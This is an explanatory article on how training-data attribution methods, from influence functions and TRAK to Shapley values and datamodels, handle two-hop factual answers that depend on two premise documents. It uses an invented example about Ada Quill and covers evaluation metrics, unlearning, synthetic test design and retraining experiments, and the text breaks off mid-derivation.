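# Do attribution methods find both documents behind a two-hop factual answer?

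## Two-hop answers, premise documents and attribution scores

Training-data attribution traces a machine-learning model's output back to the training examples behind it. For a language model, which learns from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues, those examples are documents. An attribution method scores every training document for its contribution to a particular answer. Most tests of these methods use facts that a single document contains in full. It is harder to attribute an answer that depends on two documents, neither of which is enough alone.

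Suppose a training corpus contains these two documents about invented people:

- Document A: "Ada Quill is married to Tomas Verrin."
- Document B: "Tomas Verrin was born in Lunmark."

After training, someone asks the model "Where was Ada Quill's spouse born?" and the model replies "Lunmark". This is a two-hop question, because answering it means joining two facts. Tomas Verrin, who links the facts, is the bridge entity. Document A, which links the subject of the question to him, is the first premise document, and document B, which links him to the answer, is the second. The example meets three conditions:

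1. The bridge entity appears in neither the question nor the reply.
2. No training document names Ada Quill together with Lunmark.
3. Both premises do exist in writing. Document A names the subject with the bridge entity, and document B names the bridge entity with the answer.

Under the first condition, the model has to combine the facts internally, without writing "Tomas Verrin" as an intermediate step. This is called latent composition. The second condition rules out the most obvious shortcut, learning the answer from a document that states it directly, but other shortcuts remain. For example, if most people in the corpus come from Lunmark, a model could answer "Lunmark" to almost any question about a birthplace and be right about Ada Quill's spouse by luck.

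Research on language models often uses two-hop questions. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is his mother, Lula. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) also builds each query from two facts, the second of which starts from the person or thing that the first ends with. Yang and colleagues warn that a model may reach its prediction by several routes at once, ranging from matching words that often occur together to multi-hop reasoning. So a correct answer does not establish that the model used documents A and B, even if the model can combine facts.

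### Three families of score

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) lists several uses for attribution scores: explaining predictions, debugging models, valuing data, detecting poisoned or mislabelled examples, and choosing training data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds crediting and compensating the people who hold rights in the data. In most of these uses, someone reads, removes or pays for the top-ranked documents and never looks at the rest.

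An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training document carried slightly less weight in training. Researchers use it in place of the leave-one-out effect, which they could measure directly only by retraining the model once per document. The estimate is based on gradients. A text's gradient gives the direction in which training on that text would push the model's parameters. The method corrects these gradients with a matrix that describes the curvature of the model's prediction error, but for a large model that matrix is too big to handle exactly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply the method for the first time to language models with at least 810 million parameters.

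TRAK also compares gradients, but it first compresses each one into a much shorter vector by random projection. It works with the model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the correct output to the probability of everything else. It treats a trained network as if it were a simple linear classifier, for which statisticians already had a good estimate of the leave-one-out effect.

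Retrieval scores come from search technology. The standard one, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight, and does not use the model. Other retrieval scores compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) included BM25 as a baseline in the first quantitative benchmark for tracing facts to training examples. On real-world facts, BM25 ranked a correct document higher, on average, than the gradient-based and embedding-based scores did, even after the researchers had tuned those scores extensively.

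### What makes a document correct

That comparison depends on which of two senses of "correct" researchers use. In the entailment sense, a document is correct if it supports the fact, so that a reader could work out the answer from it alone. In the causal sense, a document is correct if removing it from the training data changes the model's answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, call the entailment sense "attribution" and the causal sense "influence", whereas most other work uses "attribution" for both.

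The documents that entail an answer may not be the ones whose removal changes it. If twenty documents, instead of one, gave Tomas Verrin's birthplace, all twenty would entail it, but removing any single one would probably not change the reply. If the corpus contained hundreds of notices about other people born in Lunmark, none would entail anything about Verrin, but together they would make "Lunmark" a likely completion after "born in", and removing them might change the reply.

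Park and colleagues measured this gap by retraining. They took 50 factual queries that the language model mT5-small answered correctly after further training on a set of encyclopedia abstracts, then removed groups of abstracts and repeated the training. Accuracy fell by 12% without the abstracts that the benchmark labels as expressing the facts, by 10% without those most similar to the queries according to BM25, and by 34% without those that TRAK ranked highest. However, TRAK was clearly worse than BM25 at finding the labeled abstracts.

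One explanation Park and colleagues offer is two-hop answering. A model could learn "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt" from separate abstracts and combine them to answer "Which country is home to the largest pyramid?" The benchmark would label neither abstract as correct for that question, since neither expresses the whole fact. Park and colleagues also consider label errors and learning from sentence patterns. For example, a model might use a sentence about Bulgaria and Bulgarians to work out that a person from Korea is Korean. The experiment does not separate these explanations, so the 34% does not measure how often the model combined facts.

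Other researchers have designed their experiments to avoid this difficulty. Akyürek and colleagues note that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu, so they built a second dataset, with made-up entities and random relations, in which such indirect inference is impossible. Sindlinger and colleagues require that specific training examples have the property they trace, and acknowledge that this is an idealisation because a model may acquire a property by composition. Both choices are reasonable for testing single facts, but they exclude cases like Ada Quill's.

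The entailment sense of "correct" needs restating for two-hop questions, because neither document entails the answer by itself. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that mostly require two paragraphs, using a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The paragraphs were search results rather than training data, but the same reasoning applies. A single correct paragraph received an average entailment probability of 0.103, and both correct paragraphs together received 0.560. A correct paragraph plus an irrelevant one received only 0.127, so the increase did not come from the longer text. On a dataset where one paragraph is enough, the same procedure gave correct paragraphs 0.693. Entailment should therefore be tested on the pair. Document A counts as correct if A and B together entail the answer and B alone does not,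 and the same goes for B.

The causal sense is easier to apply to two-hop answers, but it can give a different result from entailment. If the model joined documents A and B, removing either one should change its reply. If the model guessed "Lunmark" from the general pattern of birthplaces, removing them may change nothing. An attribution method that ranked both documents low would then be right about the cause and wrong about entailment. So a premise document's low rank is hard to interpret without some evidence that the document influenced the model. A high rank is also hard to interpret, since document B might rank highly only because it contains the word "Lunmark", as many other documents might. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 66% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for facts learned from Wikipedia named only one of the two entities in the fact. Documents A and B would both fall into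 that category, since A lacks the answer and B lacks the subject.

### Counting one document or both

Recall@k is the share of the correct documents that appear among the k highest-ranked. For a question with two premise documents, it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, the values *ORDER* (2026) gives for the two-document questions in its search experiments. A method's overall recall@k is the average over many questions.

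Both-premise recall is the share of questions for which both premise documents rank among the top k. Finding only one of them does not count. Research on multi-document question answering has used this measure for some time under other names. The survey *Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022) calls it "paragraph exact match" and, with a cutoff, acc@k. *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) calls it Perfect Recall and tested how well it predicts the share of questions a system answers exactly right. Across the search configurations tested, its rank correlation with that share was 0.76, compared with 0.69 for ordinary recall. This modest advantage comes from systems that read the retrieved documents when answering, so it does not transfer directly to training data.

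The difference between the two measures can be large even when the average looks good. Suppose a method finds document A for 80 questions out of 100 and the corresponding document B for 80 out of 100. Ordinary recall is 80%. How often the method finds both depends on whether the misses fall on the same questions:

| Where the misses fall | Both found | Exactly one found | Neither found | Recall@k | At least one found |
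|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same 20 questions | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Independently | 64 | 32 | 4 | 80% | 96% |
| On 40 different questions | 60 | 40 | 0 | 80% | 100% |

Both-premise recall therefore lies between 60% and 80%, and equals 64% if the two searches succeed independently (0.8 × 0.8). Some studies use the name Recall@k for the measure in the last column. Chang and colleagues define Recall@10 as the proportion of facts for which a document that entails the fact appears in the top ten. This definition works when a single document is enough to support the answer. If it were applied to premise documents, the bottom row of the table would score highest, even though the method finds both documents least often there.

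Mean reciprocal rank, the other common measure, has the same problem. It is the average across queries of one divided by the rank of the first correct document, so the ranks of any later correct documents don't affect it. If document A ranks 2nd, the reciprocal rank is 0.5 whether document B ranks 40th or last in the corpus.

Assuming equal rates of 80% is also generous. The question names Ada Quill but not Tomas Verrin, so a score that depends on the question's wording should find document A more easily. Kumar observed this with embeddings on HotpotQA questions with a bridge entity. The embeddings were better at separating irrelevant paragraphs from the paragraph without the answer (0.927) than from the paragraph with it (0.796), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a method found document A for 95% of questions and document B for 40%, ordinary recall would be 67.5%, but both-premise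 recall could not exceed 40%.

Repetition can hide a missing premise too. If five documents record the marriage and one gives the birthplace, a method that finds all five and misses the one has an ordinary recall of 83%. It makes more sense then to count a premise as found when at least one of its documents is in the top k, and to require this of both premises. The choice of k also needs care. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) sets it equal to the number of correct documents. For Ada Quill, k would be two, so a single irrelevant document ranked above either premise would push a premise out of the top k.

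### Deleting a fact and tracing a private detail

Missing one of the two premise documents matters to anyone trying to remove information from a model. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls a removal "superficial" if the model has lost the target fact but someone could still deduce it from facts the model retains. Training the model not to answer the question about Ada Quill's spouse, while leaving the two premises alone, would be superficial in this sense. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six removal methods on three models and found that success on direct questions does not reliably predict success on indirect ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, negative preference optimization reduced accuracy by 72% on direct questions and by 61% on questions that chain two facts. Gradient ascent, a cruder method, reduced accuracy by 72%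 on direct questions and by 83% on chained ones.

The model needs both Ada Quill's marriage (document A) and Tomas Verrin's birthplace (document B) to give the two-hop answer, so removing either document is enough to prevent it. But the choice matters to the people concerned. Removing document A does not protect Verrin's birthplace, because the model can still answer "Where was Tomas Verrin born?" Removing document B protects the birthplace, but the model can still state whom Quill married. An operator who sees only one of the documents cannot weigh these options and may not realise there is a choice.

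Tracing the source of a private detail is simplest when the model has copied it. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) sampled repeatedly from the language model Pythia-6.9B, using 500 documents that contained a real identifier such as an email address. For 83 of them, the model reproduced the exact identifier but did not do so when given a mismatched opening, so Maricato could tie each leak to one document. When a model composes a detail from two documents, neither one contains the whole detail. Suppose Ada Quill complains that a model revealed her spouse's birthplace, Lunmark. Document A never mentions Lunmark and document B never mentions her, so an investigator who finds only one of them could reasonably conclude that it was unrelated to the complaint.

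## Synthetic tests in which a model must join two documents

To check whether an attribution method ranks both premise documents highly, a researcher has to know which documents they are, and this is hard to establish with real facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues discuss a query about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without working out the year. The researchers therefore left out queries whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. This makes a correct answer better evidence that the model combined two facts, but it does not show which documents the model learned them from.

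Researchers can solve this problem by inventing the facts. If a researcher makes up Ada Quill, Tomas Verrin and Lunmark, and writes documents A and B, a model can learn where Quill's spouse comes from only from those two documents. The researcher can then look up the rank that an attribution method gives each one.

These tests need a correct answer to attribute, and the main difficulty is getting the model to produce one. Language models often recall two facts when asked about them separately but fail to join them unless they can write out the intermediate step.

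### Models that know both facts and fail to join them

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ran an experiment very close to the Ada Quill example. They invented 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birthplace. They wrote each chain's two facts as separate question-and-answer documents, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these documents. For 450 of the chains, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, with and without written reasoning, to teach them to join facts. For the other 243, they trained only on the single facts and kept the two-hop question for the test.

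All four models learned the single facts, and they did well on the 243 test questions when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, their accuracy was no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers also measured the probability of the correct city, which was about the same as that of a city taken at random from the other test answers. Attribution methods such as influence functions and TRAK can score any output, including one the model did not give, so a researcher could still ask which documents made "Lunmark" more likely. But in this experiment, training on the two premises had not made the correct city more likely.

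Fine-tuning might store facts differently from pretraining, so Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch. They wrote five versions of a biography for each of 100,000 invented people and gave every person six attributes, a friend and an enemy. One group also appeared in documents that combined two facts, while the held-out group appeared only in biographies. Trained on biographies alone, the model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about held-out people and 1% of two-hop questions. They then tried nine kinds of extra document for the first group. The best mixture raised two-hop accuracy in that group to 76%, but none of the nine raised it above 2% for held-out people.

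Two of the nine results are less informative because the model recalled only 37% and 40% of the single facts about held-out people, and it cannot join facts it has forgotten. Recall was probably low because the extra documents took up much of the training mix. In the mixture that reached 76%, recall for held-out people was still 82%, so the failure to join their facts is clearer. The 76% itself is weak evidence of joining, because the extra documents contained composed statements about the people it was measured on, which the model may have memorised. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations specific to each person.

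Models do join some real facts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains of well-known facts. Each model knew at least 19 of the 20 facts at each step, but answered only 11 to 14 of the combined questions, depending on the model and the wording. A typical error was to reply with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. Among larger models, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* without written reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. The models learned all of these facts in pretraining, though, so nobody knows which documents the facts came from.

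### Which facts a model can join

Much of this research starts from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), by Boshi Wang and colleagues. They trained small transformers from scratch on single facts and on two-hop facts that combined some of them. Long after the models had memorised the training data, they began to answer new two-hop questions correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. But they did so only when the bridge entity, which links the two facts, had already served as a bridge in a two-hop training example. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that grokking and the formation of the internal circuit that joins facts can each occur without the other.

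Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced a model's difficulty with two-hop questions to the second fact. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 symbolic entities. They built two-hop training examples from 95% of these facts, and the model saw the other 5% only as single facts. After long training, the model answered new questions that combined two facts from the 95%. Later it also improved on questions whose first fact came from the 5%, but when the second fact did, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

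This complicates attribution tests because it suggests that the model can answer the question about Ada Quill's spouse only if it has already used Verrin's birthplace as the second step of another question. Suppose the corpus says that Mira Dalgaard's cousin is Tomas Verrin and that Mira Dalgaard's cousin was born in Lunmark. These two statements give the model the practice it needs, but they also imply Verrin's birthplace, so document B is no longer the only source of that fact.

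### Where the network looks up each fact

A transformer processes its input through its layers in a fixed order. To answer the question in one pass, it has to identify Tomas Verrin in the earlier layers and then use him to find Lunmark in the later ones. *Hopping Too Late* found this sequence in pretrained models, which identify the bridge entity early and start on the second fact much later. If a model stores Verrin's birthplace only in the early layers, it identifies him too late to look up the birthplace.

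Balesni and colleagues tested whether the failure comes from the order in which the model's layers store the two facts. If facts ended up in random layers, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second in about half of all chains, so accuracy should be around 50%. They then forced this order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts only into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts only into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy did not improve, so storage order cannot be the whole explanation.

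Zhang and colleagues looked inside their eight-layer model and found that it had identified the bridge entity by layer 5, but the layers above failed to use it to look up the second fact. When the model trains on a single fact such as "Tomas Verrin was born in Lunmark", its lower layers find Lunmark and the upper layers only have to turn that result into an output, so the upper layers never learn to start from Verrin and look up his birthplace. In support of this, a simple linear formula reproduced almost everything the upper layers did with single facts but was much less accurate for two-hop questions. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, from the research group EleutherAI, also supports this explanation. The amount that transformers of different sizes could learn was consistent with the hypothesis that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop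 questions without written reasoning.

Balesni and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model may represent the bridge entity differently as an output than as an input. Document A trains the model to output "Tomas Verrin", and Document B trains it to respond to that name as an input. Neither document forces the two internal representations to match, so the model may be unable to use the result of the first lookup in the second.

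*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this idea on real bridge entities. Shi fine-tuned models on changed facts, such as a person's new country of citizenship, and then asked for that country's head of state. Replacing the model's internal state at the bridge with its state when reading the country's name in a neutral sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from between 21% and 28%, depending on the training method, to about 54%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. So the model could do the second lookup once it had the bridge in the right form. This is good evidence for the mismatch, but only for bridge entities that the model knew from pretraining. An invented one like Tomas Verrin may not have a well-formed representation to insert.

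If the two forms don't match, a researcher can train the model to match them. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added training examples in which a bridge entity maps to itself, so that "Tomas Verrin" is both the input and the output. Trained with these examples but without two-hop questions, models of three modern architectures answered nearly all two-hop questions when each subject belonged to only one chain. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of chains per subject rose to nine.

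Lin and colleagues also proved, for a simplified one-layer model, that composition succeeds with the identity examples and fails without them. In that model, each input word adds a fixed score to every possible output, and the output with the highest total wins:

score(Lunmark) = w(Ada Quill, Lunmark) + w(spouse, Lunmark) + w(born, Lunmark)

Document B and the identity example together give the input "Tomas Verrin" high scores for two outputs, "Tomas Verrin" and "Lunmark". Document A gives the input "Ada Quill" a high score for "Tomas Verrin". Gradient descent favours solutions in which inputs share score patterns, so Ada Quill's pattern comes to resemble Tomas Verrin's, including the raised score for "Lunmark". The word "born" then raises the scores of places above those of people, so "Lunmark" scores highest.

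This model answers through a direct link from Ada Quill to Lunmark, without looking up the spouse. It learned that link from documents that do not mention the two together. Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut, and they found signs of it in large pretrained models too. After fine-tuning on single facts, those models gave the correct city a higher probability even when the prompt left out the first relation, as in "the novel was born in the city of". For attribution, the difference between a direct link and two lookups may matter less than it seems, because the answer depends on documents A and B either way.

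Another remedy is to run the same layers twice, so that the second pass can use what the first pass stored. With this looped design, Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy to 97% when only the second fact was reserved and to 84% when both were. But when Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tried an ordinary looped transformer on another invented corpus, it answered at most 1.2% of the questions with unfamiliar bridge entities. The results may differ because Zhang and Chen used two to four two-hop examples per single fact, while Zhang and colleagues used about seven.

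Zhang and Chen then built a looped model that feeds the bridge entity into the second pass as an input word. One version answered about 99% of these questions correctly when trained to predict only the final answer. When they trained it to predict every word, as language models do, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%, although it still recalled every individual fact. A model that can join documents A and B at one point in training may therefore lose that ability by the end, so researchers should measure two-hop accuracy on the same saved version of the model they use for attribution.

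### Building a valid two-document test

The steps below combine the controls from these experiments with a few additions that attribution needs.

1. Invent the subject, the bridge entity and the answer, and pair them at random. Names should not hint at places, or the model could guess that someone with an Italian-sounding name comes from an Italian-sounding town. Balesni and colleagues used ordinary words, such as "Hay" for a person and "Showing" for a city. Every city should also be the birthplace of the same number of people.

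2. Keep the subject and the answer out of the same document, everywhere in the corpus. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts of a chain in one document, the models began to answer two-hop questions. In the online discussion of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a reader objected that the models might only have learned which names and cities go together, and one of the researchers agreed that they should have compared the result with guessing among the cities in the document. Two-hop training examples about other people are acceptable as long as they do not reveal a fact from a test chain.

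3. Check that the model knows both facts separately, using questions worded differently from the training documents. Balesni and colleagues reused the training questions for this check, so it shows only that the models had learned those wordings. The direction of each fact matters too. Models that learn "A is B" often cannot answer questions about "B is A", so a document that begins with Tomas Verrin and ends with Ada Quill may not teach the model who Ada Quill's spouse is.

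4. Ban written reasoning. Ask for the answer only, allow only replies from a list of valid cities, and reject any reply that contains the bridge entity. Models that reason in a hidden scratchpad are unsuitable unless the researcher can switch the scratchpad off.

5. Test for guessing. One check is to compare the model's accuracy with its score when the correct answers are shuffled among the questions. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, use a stricter one. They ask a version of the question without the subject and another without the first relation, and keep a chain only if the model gets both single facts right and both incomplete questions wrong. For Llama 3.1 70B, 10,059 English chains about real entities passed, and the model answered 3,538 of their two-hop questions correctly (35%).

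This check could also discard the direct links that Lin and colleagues describe, since a model with such a link might reply "Lunmark" to "Where was Ada Quill born?" Asking the same question about other invented people would separate a link from a guess. If "Lunmark" is much more probable for Ada Quill than for them, the difference must come from documents about her chain. Retraining without each premise document is the most direct check, though it takes far more compute.

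6. Add decoy documents that share one entity with the chain. Without them, a method could find both premises just by matching names. In an otherwise empty corpus, any document that mentions Ada Quill is document A.

   | Decoy document | Entity in common | What it means if the decoy outranks the premise |
   |---|---|---|
   | "Ada Quill studied botany in Hesselby." | Subject | The method matches the subject's name and ignores the marriage |
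   | "Tomas Verrin plays the cello." | Bridge | The method detects the bridge entity but not his birthplace |
   | "Mira Dalgaard was born in Lunmark." | Answer | The method matches the answer, or the wording of birthplace sentences |

Every chain should have the same number of decoys, and every city should have the same number of decoy births. Decoys take up training time, as the extra documents did for Karmim and colleagues, so the checks in steps 3 to 5 should come after the decoys are added.

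7. Vary the number of paraphrases of each premise independently. Balesni and colleagues wrote 30 for both facts, and Karmim and colleagues wrote five versions of every biography. With equal numbers, a test cannot show how repetition affects the ranking. If a real corpus gives the marriage once and the birthplace thirty times, a method might miss document B because each copy contributes so little, or because it handles second facts badly. Using 1, 5 or 30 paraphrases for each premise gives nine combinations. With 693 chains, each combination would have 77, assigned at random.

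The experiments suggest that most ordinary language models would fail such a test at step 5, because they know both facts but cannot answer the combined question. A researcher could still use the chains the models get right, but there may be very few, and they are the most likely to be lucky guesses.

### When the model already knows one of the facts

The task becomes easier if only one fact is new. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, which linked fictional people to real things. For example, the model learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. A two-hop question then asked for something the model had learned in pretraining, such as who created that language. The model correctly answered over 99% of questions about the new facts, about 65% of questions about the old facts, and about 20% of the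 two-hop questions without written reasoning. The two-hop result is well above chance, and the model could not have memorised the answers, because the people did not exist.

It is still unclear why one new fact works when two do not. In the online discussion, one of the researchers had no good explanation but suggested that a model may need to see an entity in many facts before it can use that entity as a bridge. Shi later repeated the test and got 17% with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a training objective that makes the model represent the new fact's object as it would when reading the object's name raised accuracy to 49%. The ceiling was 67%, the model's accuracy when the question named the real entity directly. The extra objective adds a training signal that is not in any document, which makes it harder to say how much of an answer the documents explain.

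These tests provide correct answers to attribute, but the location of only one premise document is known. The researchers wrote the sentence about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, but the fact that Martin Odersky created Scala could come from any of thousands of pages in Llama's pretraining data, which Meta has not published. The tests can therefore show whether a method finds the document the researchers wrote, usually the easier of the two, but not how often it finds both.

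Reversing the design would help with the second premise. The researcher would choose a real person whose spouse the model already knows and invent a new fact about the spouse. Balesni and colleagues did not try this, though they mention that Jiahai Feng, whose earlier experiments they built on, ran something similar. Together, the two designs would test a method on each premise, but never on both for the same answer. Testing both at once requires a fully invented chain, and in the experiments described above, only small models trained from scratch, with looped layers or identity examples to help them, reliably joined such chains.

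## Retraining without one premise, the other, or both

Influence functions and TRAK both estimate the results of retraining, so retraining is the natural reference for judging their scores. With two premises, a researcher needs to retrain without each document separately and also without both.

### Four models for one question

The smallest complete experiment on the question "Where was Ada Quill's spouse born?" uses four models that differ only in their training data. One trains on every document, one on all but document A, one on all but document B, and one on all but A and B. The researcher asks each model the question and records 1 if it answers "Lunmark" and 0 otherwise.

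If the model really joins the two documents, the results should be 1, 0, 0 and 0. That gives:

- Leave-one-out effect of document A: 1 − 0 = 1
- Leave-one-out effect of document B: 1 − 0 = 1
- Additive score for the pair: 1 + 1 = 2
- Effect of joint removal: 1 − 0 = 1

The additive score is twice the real effect, and the interaction term is 1 − 2 = −1, because removing document A already makes the answer wrong and removing document B as well can have no further effect.

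If training starts without either premise, adding document A or document B alone adds nothing, but adding both adds 1, which is more than the sum of their separate effects. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, call such training examples synergistic, and call examples redundant if their combined influence is less than the sum. For example, two documents are redundant if either is enough by itself, so that removing one changes nothing but removing both loses the answer.

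Other results are possible, and they help to separate joining from guessing:

| All documents | Without A | Without B | Without both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The answer needs both documents |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Document B was enough, perhaps because it made "Lunmark" a likely guess |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The model guessed from other documents |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The model never joined the facts, so there is no correct answer to explain |

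Balesni and colleagues' experiment with two invented facts would probably have produced the bottom row. The top row is consistent with either two lookups or the direct link that Lin and colleagues described.

In practice the researcher would measure the probability of "Lunmark", which would fall somewhere between 0 and 1. The joint effect would still be half the sum of the two leave-one-out effects, in probability or log probability, as long as the three incomplete models give "Lunmark" equally low probabilities.

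In the ideal case, leave-one-out ranks both premises at the top, because documents A and B each have an effect of 1 and decoys such as "Tomas Verrin plays the cello" have an effect of 0. Composition makes the sum of the two scores wrong, but it doesn't change this ranking.

### When one premise appears three times

Now suppose that three documents, A1, A2 and A3, record the marriage and only document B gives the birthplace. The model answers correctly if its training data includes document B and at least one of the marriage documents. Removing any one marriage document changes nothing, because the other two still record the marriage, but removing document B makes the model answer incorrectly. Leave-one-out therefore gives document B an effect of 1 and each marriage document an effect of 0, the same as a decoy, so it misses the marriage premise.

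The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by averaging over different starting points. If we add the documents to the training data one at a time, we can measure how much each one changes the result. A document's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

Document B completes the answer unless it is added first, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so its Shapley value is 3/4. Document A1 completes the answer only if document B is added first and A1 second, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Each marriage document therefore has a value of 1/12, and the four values add up to 1, the full effect of having all the documents.

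Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, show that leave-one-out effects and Shapley values are two readings of the same curve. Include every other document with probability t, and work out how much adding the document in question raises the result on average. In this example the curves are:

- Document B: 1 − (1 − t)³
- Each marriage document: t(1 − t)²

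The leave-one-out effect is the curve's value at t = 1, where all the other documents are present. The Shapley value is the curve's average over t from 0 to 1, and the Banzhaf value is the curve's value at t = 1/2.

| Score | Document B | Each marriage document | A decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 7/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Shapley | 3/4 | 1/12 | 0 |

So leave-one-out misses a premise more because the premise is repeated than because the answer combines two premises. In real training, the effects would not be exactly zero, since a model trained on two statements of the marriage might recall it slightly less well than one trained on three. But these effects would be small and hard to distinguish from noise.

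The problem gets worse with more copies. If both premises have 30 paraphrases, as in Balesni and colleagues' corpus, removing any one of the 60 documents should leave the answer intact, so leave-one-out finds neither premise. Each document's Shapley value is 1/60. If there are 30 marriage documents and one birthplace document, the birthplace document has a Shapley value of about 0.97 and each marriage document has about 0.001. A decoy's value is 0, so an estimate would need to be very accurate to distinguish a marriage document from a decoy.

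Gradient-based scores have a similar problem. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) note in *Simfluence* that influence functions split credit evenly among redundant examples, so 100 examples of an essential fact could all rank below a single example of something less important.

One remedy is to treat all documents that state the same fact as a unit. Removing all three marriage documents at once brings back the results 1, 0, 0 and 0. This is easy in an invented corpus, where the researcher wrote the paraphrases and knows which belong together, but in a real corpus someone would first have to find every document that mentions the marriage.

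### Predicting the result of retraining

Retraining on every combination of documents is impossible for all but the smallest corpora, since n documents give 2ⁿ combinations. Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, require only a sample of them. The researcher retrains on each sampled combination, records the result, and fits a formula that predicts the result from which documents (or groups of documents) were in the training data. The formula can then predict the results for untried combinations.

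The simplest version is linear. It has a baseline plus a fixed contribution for each document:

prediction = baseline + (contribution of A, if present) + (contribution of B, if present)

No linear formula fits the ideal two-hop case, in which the model answers correctly only when trained on both documents. In a linear formula, the result with both documents plus the result with neither must equal the result with A alone plus the result with B alone. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, the first sum is 1 and the second is 0. The rule also fails for redundant documents, where either one is enough, because the first sum is 1 and the second is 2.

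The closest linear fit to the four models has a baseline of −1/4 and a contribution of 1/2 each for documents A and B. It predicts 3/4 with both documents, 1/4 with only one and −1/4 with neither, so every prediction is off by 1/4. Decoys have a contribution of 0, so a linear datamodel would still rank A and B at the top. A method can therefore rank the right documents without accurately predicting the effect of removing them.

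Guu and colleagues tried another alternative to adding up contributions. Their simulator predicts how the loss (the model's error) on a test question changes at each training step. In this simulator, a training example can multiply the current loss as well as add to it. For example, if two redundant examples each halve a loss that starts at 100, the first lowers it by 50 and the second by only 25.

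This handles redundancy but not composition. Suppose that training on document A alone or document B alone leaves the loss on Ada Quill's question unchanged. The simulator tracks only the loss, so after a training step on document A, it is in the same state as before. A step on document B then changes nothing either, so the simulator predicts that training on both documents has no effect on the loss.

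### Why two facts need an interaction

Heidari and colleagues worked out how complicated a datamodel has to be. Let a be 1 if document A is in the training data and 0 if not, and define b in the same way for document B. The ideal result for Ada Quill's question is then simply:

result = a × b

Any datamodel can be written as a sum of products like this one. A datamodel's interaction degree is the number of documents in the largest product it needs. A linear datamodel has degree at most 1, and the formula above has degree 2.

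Their theorem covers sets of questions where the model answers each question correctly if and only if its training data includes every group of documents that the question needs. The model's average accuracy then has an interaction degree equal to the largest number of groups that any one question needs. This is because each question contributes one product with a positive weight, and positive terms cannot cancel, so the largest product remains. A question that needs k facts from k separate groups therefore has degree k.

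Repetition raises the degree further. With three marriage documents, the result is:

result = b × [1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)]

The part in square brackets is 1 if at least one marriage document is present. Expanding the product gives a term containing all four documents, so the degree is 4. In general, the degree is the total number of documents that support any of the facts, so with 30 paraphrases of each premise it is 60. A datamodel with terms for at most two documents can represent the question exactly when each premise appears in one document, but not when premises are repeated.

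A datamodel that included every product of up to 60 documents would have far too many terms to fit. Heidari and colleagues avoid this by limiting a different quantity, the tensor rank. Roughly speaking, this is the number of products needed when each product may contain one simple factor for every document. The example with three marriage documents needs only two products:

result = b − b(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)

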